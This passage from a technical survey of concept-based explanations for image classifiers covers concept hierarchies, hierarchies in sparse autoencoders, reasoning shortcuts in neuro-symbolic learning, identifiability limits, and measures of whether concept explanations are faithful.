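Here p₊ is very close to the highest probability among the sub-concepts that imply vegetables, and p₋ is the equivalent for those that imply their absence. If "onions" has 0.8, "carrots" has 0.3 and p₋ is 0.1, the probability of vegetables is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. With "onions" at 0.8, the probability of vegetables can't fall below 0.4, whatever the other values are, which a mask doesn't guarantee.

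If a user confirms that a picture contains onions, the model also marks vegetables as present. However, it sets the other vegetable sub-concepts to zero, including "carrots", so a true correction can introduce a mistake when a kitchen contains both. Setting the others to zero makes more sense for sub-concepts that exclude each other, such as the possible values of a handwritten digit.

Adding the hierarchy had little effect on accuracy. The hierarchical model identified 74% of the birds, compared with 76% for an ordinary concept embedding model, and 78% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 79%. Sub-concept labels helped the hierarchical model rank pictures by sub-concept. On five datasets, it ranked them correctly 85 to 93% of the time when trained with the labels, compared with 73 to 88% without them.

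But a flat model, which used the same labels without a hierarchy, did equally well on the sub-concepts and identified 79% of the birds. The hierarchy's clearest benefit was that correcting sub-concepts raised accuracy more than it did in the flat model, on both birds and computer-generated kitchens.

On these five datasets, Hill and colleagues evaluated only sub-concepts that matched an entry on a list prepared beforehand, so their figures leave out directions with no recognisable meaning. ImageNet has no such list, so they asked 20 people about automatically generated names. The participants accepted 68% of the names as examples of the general concept or as equivalent to it, compared with 4% for random words. When asked whether a picture showed the named sub-concept, they said yes 55% of the time and no 39% of the time, compared with 1% yes for random pictures. The method clearly finds real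 sub-concepts, but many of its names or picture labels are wrong.

### A tree of decisions

*Concept Flow Models* uses a tree to divide the classes and gives each branching point, or node, its own concepts. The method averages the CLIP vectors for each class and groups similar classes. A language model suggests concepts, and an algorithm picks the most useful ones for each node.

The model classifies a photograph by using the concepts at each node to calculate the probability of each branch. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, adjusted by a learned constant. For example, if the probability is 0.9 that a photograph shows an animal, 0.8 that the animal is domesticated, and 0.7 that the domesticated animal is a cat, the product is about 0.50.

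The tree can keep irrelevant concepts out of a decision. In one example, a flat model's explanation for a cat included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". The tree assigned these concepts to the vehicle branch, so it couldn't use them to distinguish a cat from a dog.

It also makes random concepts less useful. CLIP represents an image by d numbers, here 512, and each concept value is a weighted sum of them. With enough different sums, a model can recover the original numbers. For example, if an image is represented by two numbers, a and b, and the concept values are a + b = 4 and a − b = 2, then a must be 3 and b must be 1. A flat layer with about d random concepts therefore contains all the information in the CLIP vector and can separate the classes as well as the vector can.

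In a tree with m nodes, each node can use only its own concepts. According to the paper's theorem, each node then needs on the order of d random concepts, so the whole tree needs on the order of m × d. With 512 dimensions and four nodes, this suggests about 2,048 random concepts instead of 512. These numbers are rough because "on the order of" leaves out a constant factor. They also apply to separating the classes completely, and a model can be fairly accurate with far fewer concepts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, a flat model reached 90% accuracy with only 64 random concepts.

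The table compares flat and tree models that have the same total number of concepts. The trees have four nodes.

| Dataset | Concepts | Flat, random | Flat, relevant | Tree, random | Tree, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| Birds | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% |

On CIFAR-10, choosing relevant concepts raised accuracy by less than two points in the flat model but by 15 points in the tree. The tree's accuracy therefore depends much more on what its concepts mean. When the researchers gave every node as many random concepts as the whole flat model had, the difference between the two designs almost disappeared, as expected from the theorem.

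The protection was weaker on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With 400 concepts, each node had about 100 on average, and random concepts still gave 64.9%. The tree makes leakage harder but doesn't prevent it.

Explanations also became shorter. The average number of concepts used for a class fell from 58 to 7 on CIFAR-10 and from 358 to 109 on the birds, but 109 is still too many for a person to read. Adding more levels didn't solve this, because the fixed number of concepts was then spread over more nodes and accuracy fell.

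High accuracy doesn't show that the groups make sense. When the researchers grouped the classes at random, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 92.3% to 90.8%, and on the birds it fell from 65.8% to 60.4%. A sensible path can also contain mistakes, as when the model correctly identified a belted kingfisher partly by "orange streaks" that weren't in the photograph.

### Hierarchies in sparse autoencoders

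Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of directions in no particular order, so a hierarchy could make them much easier to explore. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tests six types of autoencoder for such hierarchies. In a good hierarchy, a specific direction such as "tennis racket" should sit below a general one such as "tennis". Whenever the racket direction is active, the tennis direction should be active too, and usually at least as strongly.

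The researchers trained the autoencoders on activations from three image models, including CLIP. Each autoencoder had about 6,100 directions and kept the 64 strongest for each input. Only one type of autoencoder had a hierarchy built in, so the researchers reconstructed one for the others after training. They linked a general direction to a specific one if the general direction was active in at least 90% of the cases where the specific one was, giving more weight to strong activations. They then removed small fragments and directions with too many links. For CLIP, they used 500,000 images to draw the links and another 500,000 to evaluate them.

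The table shows the hierarchies for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

| Type of autoencoder | Directions in the hierarchy | Third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 80 |
| Separate penalties for groups of directions | 974 | 3 |
| Trained with several dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 2 |
| Trained with several limits on active directions | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Finds directions one after another | 0 | 0 |
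| Built-in hierarchy | 6,137 | 0 |

Even the standard autoencoder produced a partly sensible hierarchy, which included about a third of its directions. The directions lower in the hierarchy usually did represent more specific concepts, and those under the same general direction resembled each other. A general direction was nearly always active when one of its specific directions was, but this is weak evidence for the hierarchy because the researchers had used that condition to draw the links. The activations were otherwise inconsistent, since their strengths often didn't match and a general direction was frequently active without any of its specific ones.

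Grandien and colleagues call one of these problems soft absorption. The general and specific directions are both active, but the general one gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger, whereas in ordinary absorption the specific direction replaces the general one completely. A picture of a very clear tennis serve might then have a lower value for "tennis" than a picture of a less obvious serve. Every type with a hierarchy had many groups with this pattern. The researchers suspect that the limit on active directions causes it, since an autoencoder that already represents the serve gains little from also representing "tennis" strongly.

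The type trained with several limits had the deepest hierarchy and more consistent activations. One branch divided birds into several kinds and linked chickens to roosters, hens and eggs, but it also included angels among the birds. Another grouped swimming pools and billiard tables under "pool", probably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for both. About 1,700 directions were active on largely the same images as the most similar direction in their group. Many of these may be duplicates, so the size of the hierarchy is somewhat misleading.

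The built-in hierarchy had 361 general directions with 16 specific ones each. Its design made them activate together consistently, but their meanings didn't fit the hierarchy. For example, one general direction responded to kitchens and living rooms, while the specific ones below it had no clear connection to either. The researchers treated a direction as more specific if the images that activated it were more similar. By this measure, the supposedly specific directions were almost always less specific than the general ones. The measure seems sound, since it agreed with 94% of the links in ImageNet's human-made hierarchy.

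The reconstructed hierarchies made more sense, but the autoencoders don't use them in their calculations. If a user suppresses "birds", the direction for "roosters" can stay active unless the software follows the links and suppresses it as well. Grandien and colleagues suggest building only the top levels into the autoencoder and letting the lower ones emerge from the data.

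## Why can a model satisfy every constraint and still mean something else by its concepts?

The autoencoder with a built-in hierarchy activated its directions in the required pattern, but their meanings didn't fit the hierarchy. Concepts constrained by a logical rule can also have unintended meanings, even if the rule is correct, the model never breaks it, and every prediction is right.

### Two digits and one rule

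Suppose each picture shows two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. The label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). A neural network predicts the digits, and a fixed program applies the rule to its predictions. The training data gives the label of each picture but doesn't identify the digits.

Now suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

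| Digits in the picture | Correct label | Digits the network reads | Label from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

All four labels are correct, although the network gets every digit wrong. More pictures wouldn't expose the error, because the table already contains every possible pair. The rule can't expose it either, since the inverted digits also obey the rule.

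*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to this problem, counts the readings that fit the labels. If the network reads both digits together, it could assign any of the four pairs to each of the four pictures, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible readings. The labels are correct whenever equal digits stay equal and different digits stay different, which leaves two options for each picture. So 2⁴ = 16 readings fit, and only one of them is intended. If the network reads each digit separately, only the intended reading and the complete inversion fit. A single labelled digit would then rule out the inversion.

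### Reasoning shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network predicts concepts from the input and logical rules connect them to the label. It defines a reasoning shortcut as a solution that gets the best possible score on the training data using concepts that don't match the true ones.

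They also give a formula for the number of readings that fit. If the network can learn any reading and the data contains every combination of concepts, the number is:

∏ n_y^(n_y)

Here n_y is the number of concept combinations that produce label y, and ∏ is the product over all labels. With two digits, each XOR label has two combinations, which gives 2² × 2² = 16. With three digits, each label has four, which gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. Shortcuts disappear if every combination has its own label. For example, a label equal to twice the first digit plus the second differs for each of the four pairs.

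*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. If two concepts can be swapped without violating any constraint, the training data does not determine which is which.

To test whether models learn shortcuts in practice, Marconato and colleagues used XOR with three digits and a task in which the model adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 9. The training data covered every combination of digits. They tested three ways of adding rules to a network. DeepProbLog calculates the label's probability from the concept probabilities. The semantic loss penalises violations of the rule during training, while a separate network layer predicts the label. Logic Tensor Networks turn the rule into a formula with degrees of truth. For each method and task, the researchers trained models until they had 30 with nearly perfect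 predictions.

All the XOR models and 83 to 100% of the addition models, depending on the method, had learned shortcuts. None had when the network processed each digit separately.

Reading each digit separately works for addition because the sum of two identical digits determines their value. If they add up to 14, each must be a 7. It works for XOR only because there were three digits. Inverting 0, 0, 0 gives 1, 1, 1, which has a different XOR, so the labels rule out the inversion. With two digits, the inversion would still have fit the labels.

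### Addition with missing pairs

Separate reading is not enough if the training data leaves out too many combinations. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues used only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. If r(4) is the number the network reads when it sees a 4, the even pairs require:

r(0) + r(6) = 6

r(2) + r(8) = 10

r(4) + r(6) = 10

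r(4) + r(8) = 12

The intended reading satisfies these equations, but so does a network that reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7. Choosing r(8) determines the values for the other even digits, and six choices keep every value between 0 and 9. The odd digits also have six solutions, so 36 readings fit the data. Marconato and colleagues report 49, but their equations allow only 36.

Labels for the digits 4 and 9 should remove every shortcut, since r(4) = 4 determines the other even digits and r(9) = 9 determines the other odd ones. The table shows how well the models recognised the digits in practice. The F1 score is 100 if a model finds every example of a digit without false alarms.

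| Addition to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reward for using all digits equally often | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Both | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Both, plus reconstructing the picture | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any additions, the models scored 85 to 99 on the sums while recognising almost no digits. Digit labels alone helped little, even though they leave only one perfect solution. The equations describe perfect solutions, but training can end at an imperfect one, and some of these models misread even the labelled digits. For Logic Tensor Networks, the researchers gave the digit labels a weight of only 0.01 because the labels interfered with the rest of training.

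Adding a second task worked better in a smaller experiment, where the models saw only the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Two readings of the digits give the correct sums and eight give the correct products, but only the intended reading gives both. Models trained only on sums had an F1 score of about 0 on the digits, those trained only on products scored 38 to 78, and those trained on both scored at least 98.

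The second task helps only if it distinguishes concepts that the first one doesn't. Swapping two numbers changes neither their sum nor their product. If 4 and 5 appeared only together, a model could get both right while reading each 4 as a 5 and each 5 as a 4.

### How many solutions each remedy leaves

The two-digit XOR task is small enough to compare the remedies exactly. The table shows how many readings fit the training data, including the intended one.

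| Addition to training | Network reads both digits together | Network reads each digit separately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 |
| Reconstructing the digits from the concepts | 4 | 2 |
| Second task: are both digits 1? | 4 | 1 |
| Digits labelled in one pair for each XOR label | 4 | 1 |
| Reconstruction and those labels | 1 | 1 |

Reconstruction excludes readings that merge different pairs, such as reading both (0, 1) and (1, 0) as (0, 1), but it can't exclude the inversion, because the inversion keeps all the information.

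Each remedy has a practical drawback. Reading objects separately works only if the model can isolate them, which is easy for two digits but harder for a street scene. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* warns that a flexible network may need concept labels for every combination of concepts. A network that has learned to read the digits correctly in one pair could still misread them in another.

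If some shortcuts remain, a model's uncertainty can at least show which concepts they affect. One method, called bears, trains several concept readers and encourages them to find different solutions. Suppose one reader uses the intended digits and another inverts them. Averaging their predictions gives each digit a probability of 50%, so the user can see that the prediction is unreliable. Concepts on which the readers agree keep a high probability. According to the same introduction, 5 to 10 readers are enough in practice.

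### Pedestrians and red lights

Shortcuts matter most when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights always stops correctly. If an ambulance uses the same concepts with a rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency, it may drive towards pedestrians.

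The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. By their formula, the number of interpretations of the concepts that satisfy the constraints has about 900 digits. The model's F1 score was 71.4 for the actions but only 39.4 for the concepts. Training with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. A network trained only on the concept labels scored 60.3 on the concepts. Much of the remaining error therefore probably comes from hard images or poor labels, not from shortcuts.

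In these experiments, people supplied the rule. A concept bottleneck model usually also learns its label predictor, so both the concepts and the rule can be wrong. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call this a joint reasoning shortcut. In their example, the model must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, but the training data has no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. It could map even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct answer for every training pair, but −1 for a 4 followed by a 7.

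Bortolotti and colleagues accept some unexpected interpretations of concepts. If a model inverts a concept and its learned rule reverses the inversion, the model works as intended and the concept only needs a new name. A person with a few labelled examples can then correct the explanation without changing the model. Renaming can't repair a network that classifies both 4 and 6 as 5, because the network doesn't distinguish the two digits.

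### What unlabelled data cannot determine

Discovery methods often have neither concept labels nor a rule. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proves a limit on what such methods can find. It assumes that independent factors, such as an object's size and brightness, generate the data. A representation is disentangled if each of its parts corresponds to one factor.

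According to the theorem, data produced by two or more independent factors could equally have come from infinitely many other sets of factors, each of which mixes all the original ones. In symbols, let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be the factors, with d > 1 and the density:

p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z_d)

Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z and, almost everywhere:

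∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j

The last condition means that changing any one of the original factors changes all the new ones. An image generator that uses z can produce the same images from f(z) if it first inverts f. A method that uses only the images therefore can't determine which set of factors produced them.

Suppose size and brightness are independent, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We can define two new factors:

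f₁ = (size + brightness)/√2

f₂ = (size − brightness)/√2

The new values are also independent and follow the same bell curve. An object with size 1 and brightness 1 has new values of about 1.41 and 0. If only its size rises to 2, the new values become about 2.12 and 0.71, so both change. If the factors have other distributions, we can convert each one to a bell curve, mix them in the same way, and convert the results back.

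*Challenging Common Assumptions* leaves open the possibility that the task can be done in practice. According to Locatello and colleagues' later summary, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), methods need either some form of supervision or assumptions about both the model and the data. Such assumptions exclude the alternatives. For example, if size and brightness are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mixtures above are no longer independent, because f₁ can reach its maximum only when f₂ is 0. A method that assumes independent factors and allows only simple mixtures like these could therefore reject them.

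An assumption can also select the wrong factors if it doesn't fit the data. Sparse autoencoders assume that only a few directions are active at once, and non-negative factorisation assumes that concepts never cancel out. Neither assumption guarantees that the resulting factors match the concepts a person has in mind.

The theorem covers only independent factors, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) predicts a similar result for dependent factors. Real concepts such as black wings and a black back are dependent.

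### The right concept from the wrong part of the picture

Concept labels remove much of this ambiguity, but they don't specify what evidence the network should use. If every bird with a hooked beak in the training data is photographed over the sea, a network can learn to predict "hooked beak" from the water and still match every label.

Margeloiu and colleagues examined this in 2021 by making saliency maps for individual concepts in bottleneck models. Sinha and Zhang report that the maps highlighted the places where the concepts appeared, but also irrelevant parts of the picture, such as the background. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes from this work that a model can predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's features. However, the sanity checks of 2018 are a reason to treat such maps with caution.

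Raman and colleagues tested this more directly by covering the part of the image that contained a concept. Bottleneck models still produced certain values for it. Removing the bird's head in the "grey forehead" example had the same result.

A complete test of locality would check that covering the beak makes the model uncertain about the beak's shape, and that changing anything outside the beak leaves the prediction the same. A model can fail the first check because it infers the beak's shape from the rest of the bird, as a birder who recognises a frigatebird by its wings knows that its hidden beak is hooked. This inference is reasonable, and the usual species-level bird labels reward it. But the explanation is still misleading, because a user who reads "hooked beak" will assume that the model detected one in the photograph.

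### Training on the explanation

One response is to make the evidence part of the training objective. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed this in 2017 under the name "right for the right reasons". A person marks the parts of each input that the model shouldn't use, and training penalises the model if its output is sensitive to them. In simplified form, the loss is:

loss = usual error + λ Σᵢ mᵢ (∂s/∂xᵢ)²

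Here s is the model's output, xᵢ is a pixel, and mᵢ is 1 for a forbidden pixel and 0 otherwise. A simple saliency map displays this same derivative, so the method trains the network to have a particular explanation. We can apply the same penalty to a concept's score, for instance by penalizing the "hooked beak" score for depending on pixels outside the head.

Suppose a model's frigatebird score is a × beak + b × sea, where beak and sea are both 1 in every frigatebird photograph and both 0 in all others. If the score should be 4 for frigatebirds, weights (a, b) of (1, 3) fit the data as well as (4, 0). Adding a penalty on b² favours (4, 0). If a new photograph shows a frigatebird over land, so that sea is 0, the score drops to 1 with weights (1, 3) but stays at 4 with (4, 0).

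This penalty changes the model's weights, but it may not remove the dependence on the sea. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change. If the network adds 3 to the score whenever more than half the background is blue, the derivative of that rule is 0 for nearly every photograph, so the penalty does not discourage it. The saliency map then shows no reliance on the background, even though replacing the whole background still changes the prediction. Using the penalty also requires knowing which evidence to forbid.

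### Removing a concept

If a bottleneck model has a concept for the unwanted evidence, its designer can remove that concept. Suppose a frigatebird's score of 4 consists of 1.5 from "hooked beak", 0.5 from "long wings" and 2 from "sea". What happens next depends on what the designer removes:

- Deleting "sea" from the displayed list changes only the explanation. The score is still 4, but the list now accounts for only half of it.
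- Setting its weight to 0 changes the model, and the score falls to 2.
- Retraining the label predictor without "sea" changes the model again, because the weights of the other concepts adjust to make up for the loss.

Retraining can restore accuracy, but it can also bring back the unwanted evidence. If the encoder's score for "long wings" depends partly on the sea behind the bird, the new label predictor may give that score more weight and so continue to use the sea. Retraining the encoder as well can cause information about the sea to leak into the remaining scores.

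Koh and colleagues' experiment with shuffled backgrounds suggests that this concern is realistic. Their bottleneck models had concepts only for the birds but still made many mistakes when the backgrounds changed. A designer who removes "sea" therefore has to test the retrained model on birds photographed away from the sea.

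## How can one check that the named concepts are what the model uses?

A designer who removes "sea" from a bottleneck model still has to check whether the remaining concepts account for its predictions. Every explanation that lists concepts requires the same check, which involves three questions: are the concepts enough to reproduce the output, does the model use them, and are their names right?

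A concept can be sufficient to predict a classifier's outputs even if the classifier doesn't use it. Suppose every frigatebird in a set of photographs has a hooked beak and black wings, no other bird has either, and a classifier uses only the wings. We could still predict all its outputs from the beak. The classifier does use the direction in its activations that we call "black wings", but that name is wrong if the direction responds to any large dark shape.

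### How much of the output the concepts can reproduce

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure sufficiency with a completeness score:

score = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

If guessing gives an accuracy of 0.10, the model reaches 0.90 and the concepts alone reach 0.74, the score is 0.64/0.80 = 0.80.

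To find how accurate the model is when it uses only the concepts, the researchers measure how well each part of an image matches each concept vector and set weak matches to zero. A small network with 500 hidden units learns to turn these scores back into activations, and the rest of the original model computes the class from them.

The score can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, and the output depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd. The full set scores 1, but leaving out any one concept lowers the score to 0, because the remaining concepts carry no information about the output.

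Yeh and colleagues divide the score among the concepts using Shapley values, which average how much each concept adds to the score over every possible order of adding them. If two concepts raise the score from 0 to 1 only when both are present, the first one added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each gets an average of 0.5.

The score uses the correct labels rather than the model's outputs, so it does not increase when the concepts reproduce the model's mistakes. But an explanation of the model should account for those mistakes too.

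A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the concepts. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula for the simplest case, with one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction. Suppose half the photographs contain the concept, and the model predicts "frigatebird" for 90% of those and 20% of the rest. The best guess from the concept alone matches the model in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85% of cases. The calculation depends only on how often the concept and the prediction occur together, so a concept the model doesn't use can score as high as one it does.

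The small network on top can also inflate the score. Like a label predictor with enough random concepts, it may recover the original activations from meaningless numbers. The concepts then look complete, but the reader sees only the list of concepts, not the calculation that made them sufficient.

### Deleting and adding concepts

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers can change the concept and observe the output. In a deletion test, they remove the concepts that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the class score or the accuracy falls. The ACE paper removed a concept by painting over its pixels in grey, while the CRAFT paper set the amount of the concept to zero and rebuilt the activations. An insertion test starts with every concept at zero and adds one concept.

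Deleting a concept and inserting it can give different estimates of its contribution. Suppose the frigatebird score is 4 if a bird has both a hooked beak and black wings, and 0 otherwise. Deleting either concept lowers the score by 4, so together they seem to contribute 8 points to a score of 4. Adding either one to an empty description leaves the score at 0, so neither seems to contribute anything.

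Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, raise two further objections. It is often unclear how to delete a concept without affecting others, and an attempted deletion may not remove the information. For example, if a value of 0 for "black wings" corresponds to grey wings, setting the concept to 0 only changes the wings' colour. Similarly, covering a beak with grey paint can leave a beak-shaped patch.

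Deletion can also put the network into a state that no real image produces. Suppose a model computes:

score = 4 × beak + 10 × (beak − wings)²

In every real photograph, beak and wings are both 1 or both 0, so the second term is always 0. Deleting the wings from a frigatebird makes that term 10 and raises the score from 4 to 14, so the test measures an effect that never occurs with a real bird. Kumar and Ahuja also cite work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features.

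One study leaves deletion tests out of its comparison on the grounds that they are unreliable. That may be too strict, because a test that doesn't alter the input can't easily distinguish a concept the model uses from one that merely occurs alongside it. Filling the deleted regions with more realistic content would make deletion tests more reliable, but this requires a good model of what real images look like.

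### The formula a reader would use

Many explanations give the amount of each concept in an image and its importance for a class. A reader who wants to get from these numbers to the prediction would probably multiply them and add up the results. Kumar and Ahuja use this calculation as a simplified stand-in for the model:

estimated score = Σ importance × amount

With amounts of 0.9 and 0.2 and importances of 3 and 1, the estimate is 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9. If the model's score is 4, the error is 1.1. Surrogate Faithfulness averages this error over all classes. It also converts the scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. If the model gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the stand-in gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability error is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.2, which means the stand-in gives a fifth of the total probability to a different class than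 the model does.

Kumar and Ahuja checked this measure on an explanation they knew to be perfect. The last layer of an ordinary classifier also multiplies activations by weights and adds them up, so its own weights explain it exactly. The researchers then replaced the importances with random numbers, and then the concepts too. In the table, the percentage is how often the stand-in chose the same class as the model, and the second number is the probability error.

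| Stand-in | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network, as in the completeness score | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| Activations rebuilt without training | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| Weighted sum | 100%, 0 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

The trained network gave random concepts a much higher score than the perfect explanation. It had about a million learned weights, so its success is little evidence about the concepts. Rebuilding the activations detected the random concepts but not the random importances, because that stand-in doesn't use importances. Only the weighted sum got worse at each step. With random importances, the weighted sum still chose the same class as the model 97.5% of the time, even though most of the probability was wrong, so matching the top class is weak evidence.

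The researchers then compared seven discovery methods on a classifier of everyday objects, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Same class as the model | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| Multi-dimensional discovery, 2025 version | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Multi-dimensional discovery, original | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| Factorisation by Zhang and colleagues | 98.9% | 0.628 |
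| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| Discovery method by Yeh and colleagues | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO, based on singular value decomposition | 0.2% | 0.932 |

Even the best method misplaced about a fifth of the probability. For another model, which estimates people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average.

Kumar and Ahuja attribute many of the errors to concepts that come from a single class. CRAFT finds its chainsaw concepts in chainsaw pictures, but the test also uses them to estimate the chainsaw score of every other picture. This puts CRAFT at a disadvantage, because it is meant to explain one class at a time. CRAFT's importances are also shares of variance and aren't meant to be added up into a score, which may account for part of its error. The table shows that a reader can't work out the model's full output from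 CRAFT's numbers, but it doesn't show that CRAFT finds the wrong concepts for chainsaws.

The measure applies only to a network's final layer. The output isn't a weighted sum of the concepts in earlier layers, so even a perfect explanation of those layers could fail the test.

### What a good reconstruction guarantees

Kůr and colleagues prove several guarantees for discovery methods that can turn concept values back into activations. They compare three errors, each averaged over many inputs as a root mean square:

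completeness error ≤ output error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The output error is the resulting difference in the model's output. The completeness error is the error that remains when the rest of the model is replaced with the best possible predictor from the concept values. It is measured against the model's outputs, while the completeness score is measured against the correct labels.

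L is the largest factor by which the rest of the model can magnify a change in the activations. If the score is 3a + 4b for two activations a and b, L is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a reconstruction error of size 0.1 can change the score by at most 0.5. An error of (0.06, 0.08) changes it by the full 0.5, but an error of (0.08, −0.06), which has the same size, leaves the score unchanged because 3 × 0.08 − 4 × 0.06 = 0.

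Real errors usually fall between these extremes. In tests with 5 to 50 concepts on an ImageNet classifier, the output error was about a quarter of the limit in the last layer and a tenth of the limit slightly earlier in the network. Better predictors using the same concept values lowered the output error by at most about 9%.

The framework also covers the contributions of individual concepts. Each guarantee depends on its own assumption:

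| Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| The concept values restore the activations exactly | The concepts contain everything needed to reproduce the output |
| The rest of the model magnifies changes by at most L | The output error is at most L times the reconstruction error |
| The path from concept values to output is a weighted sum plus a constant | Contributions from deletion and insertion agree, and with the constant they add up to the output of the rebuilt model |
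| That path is curved, but only to a limited degree | The sum of the contributions differs from that output by a limited amount |

The beak and wings example violates the third assumption, because the two concepts affect the score only together. In such cases, the limit in the last row may be too loose to be useful. When Kůr and colleagues tested the limit on a curved path, it was hundreds of times larger than the actual error.

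The third guarantee applies to the rebuilt model. If the original model's score is 4 and the rebuilt model's is 3.5, contributions that add up to exactly 3.5 still leave 0.5 of the original score unexplained. None of the guarantees ensures that the concepts are meaningful. Random directions would satisfy the first assumption if they restored the activations exactly, and Kůr and colleagues state that meaning must be evaluated separately.

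### Making the rebuilt model the real one

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), short for Faithful Concept Traces, inserts a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier and passes only the rebuilt activations on to the later layers. This removes the gap between the two models, because anything the autoencoder fails to capture can't affect the output.

The layers are of a type called B-cos. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and multiplies it by a power of the cosine similarity between its weights and its input, so the output is largest when the two point in the same direction. With weights of (0.6, 0.8) and an input of (3, 4), the weighted sum is 5 and the similarity is 1, so the output is 5. The first input contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

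If a network uses B-cos layers throughout and the autoencoder has no added constants, each class score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions. This holds for any number of layers. An added constant would break the sums because it would belong to no concept or pixel. In one example, "yellow" contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

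Even if the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the output, they do not predict what happens when we remove a concept. If the second input in the example becomes 0, the weighted sum is 1.8 and the similarity falls to 0.6. With the simplest power, 1, the output is 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08. The output falls by 3.92, more than the 3.2 that the second input had contributed, because removing that input also reduces the first input's contribution.

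Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also ran deletion tests, using images from 50 ImageNet classes. Deleting concepts in order of their contributions lowered the class score and accuracy faster than ordering them by gradients or by Sobol indices, the measure CRAFT uses. The comparison put Sobol indices at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to limit the random changes to 4 sets instead of CRAFT's 32. With thousands of concepts, even 4 sets took more than 32,000 runs of the model per image.

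In an early layer, deleting only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. The cause was a small group of concepts that were active in every image and probably represented average activations. The model depends on them, but they can't explain why it chose one class over another. When the researchers left these concepts in place, accuracy no longer collapsed, and the contributions still ranked the other concepts better than the alternatives did.

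The models lost less than 3% accuracy on ImageNet compared with the same networks without autoencoders. Because all classes share the same concepts, the explanations can also help explain mistakes. In one case, the model mistook basketball for volleyball, and the concepts that supported both classes included a ball, sports shirts and limbs.

These names are not part of the calculation, so the contribution would be equally exact under any name. For the limbs, the best of the top three suggestions from an automatic naming tool was "flexible".

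### Accurate predictions from wrongly named concepts

Post-hoc bottleneck models get their concept names from outside the network. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (June 2026), Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues tested whether the concepts match those names. They call a concept layer faithful if its values match the true concepts as closely as possible on the images the model has to classify.

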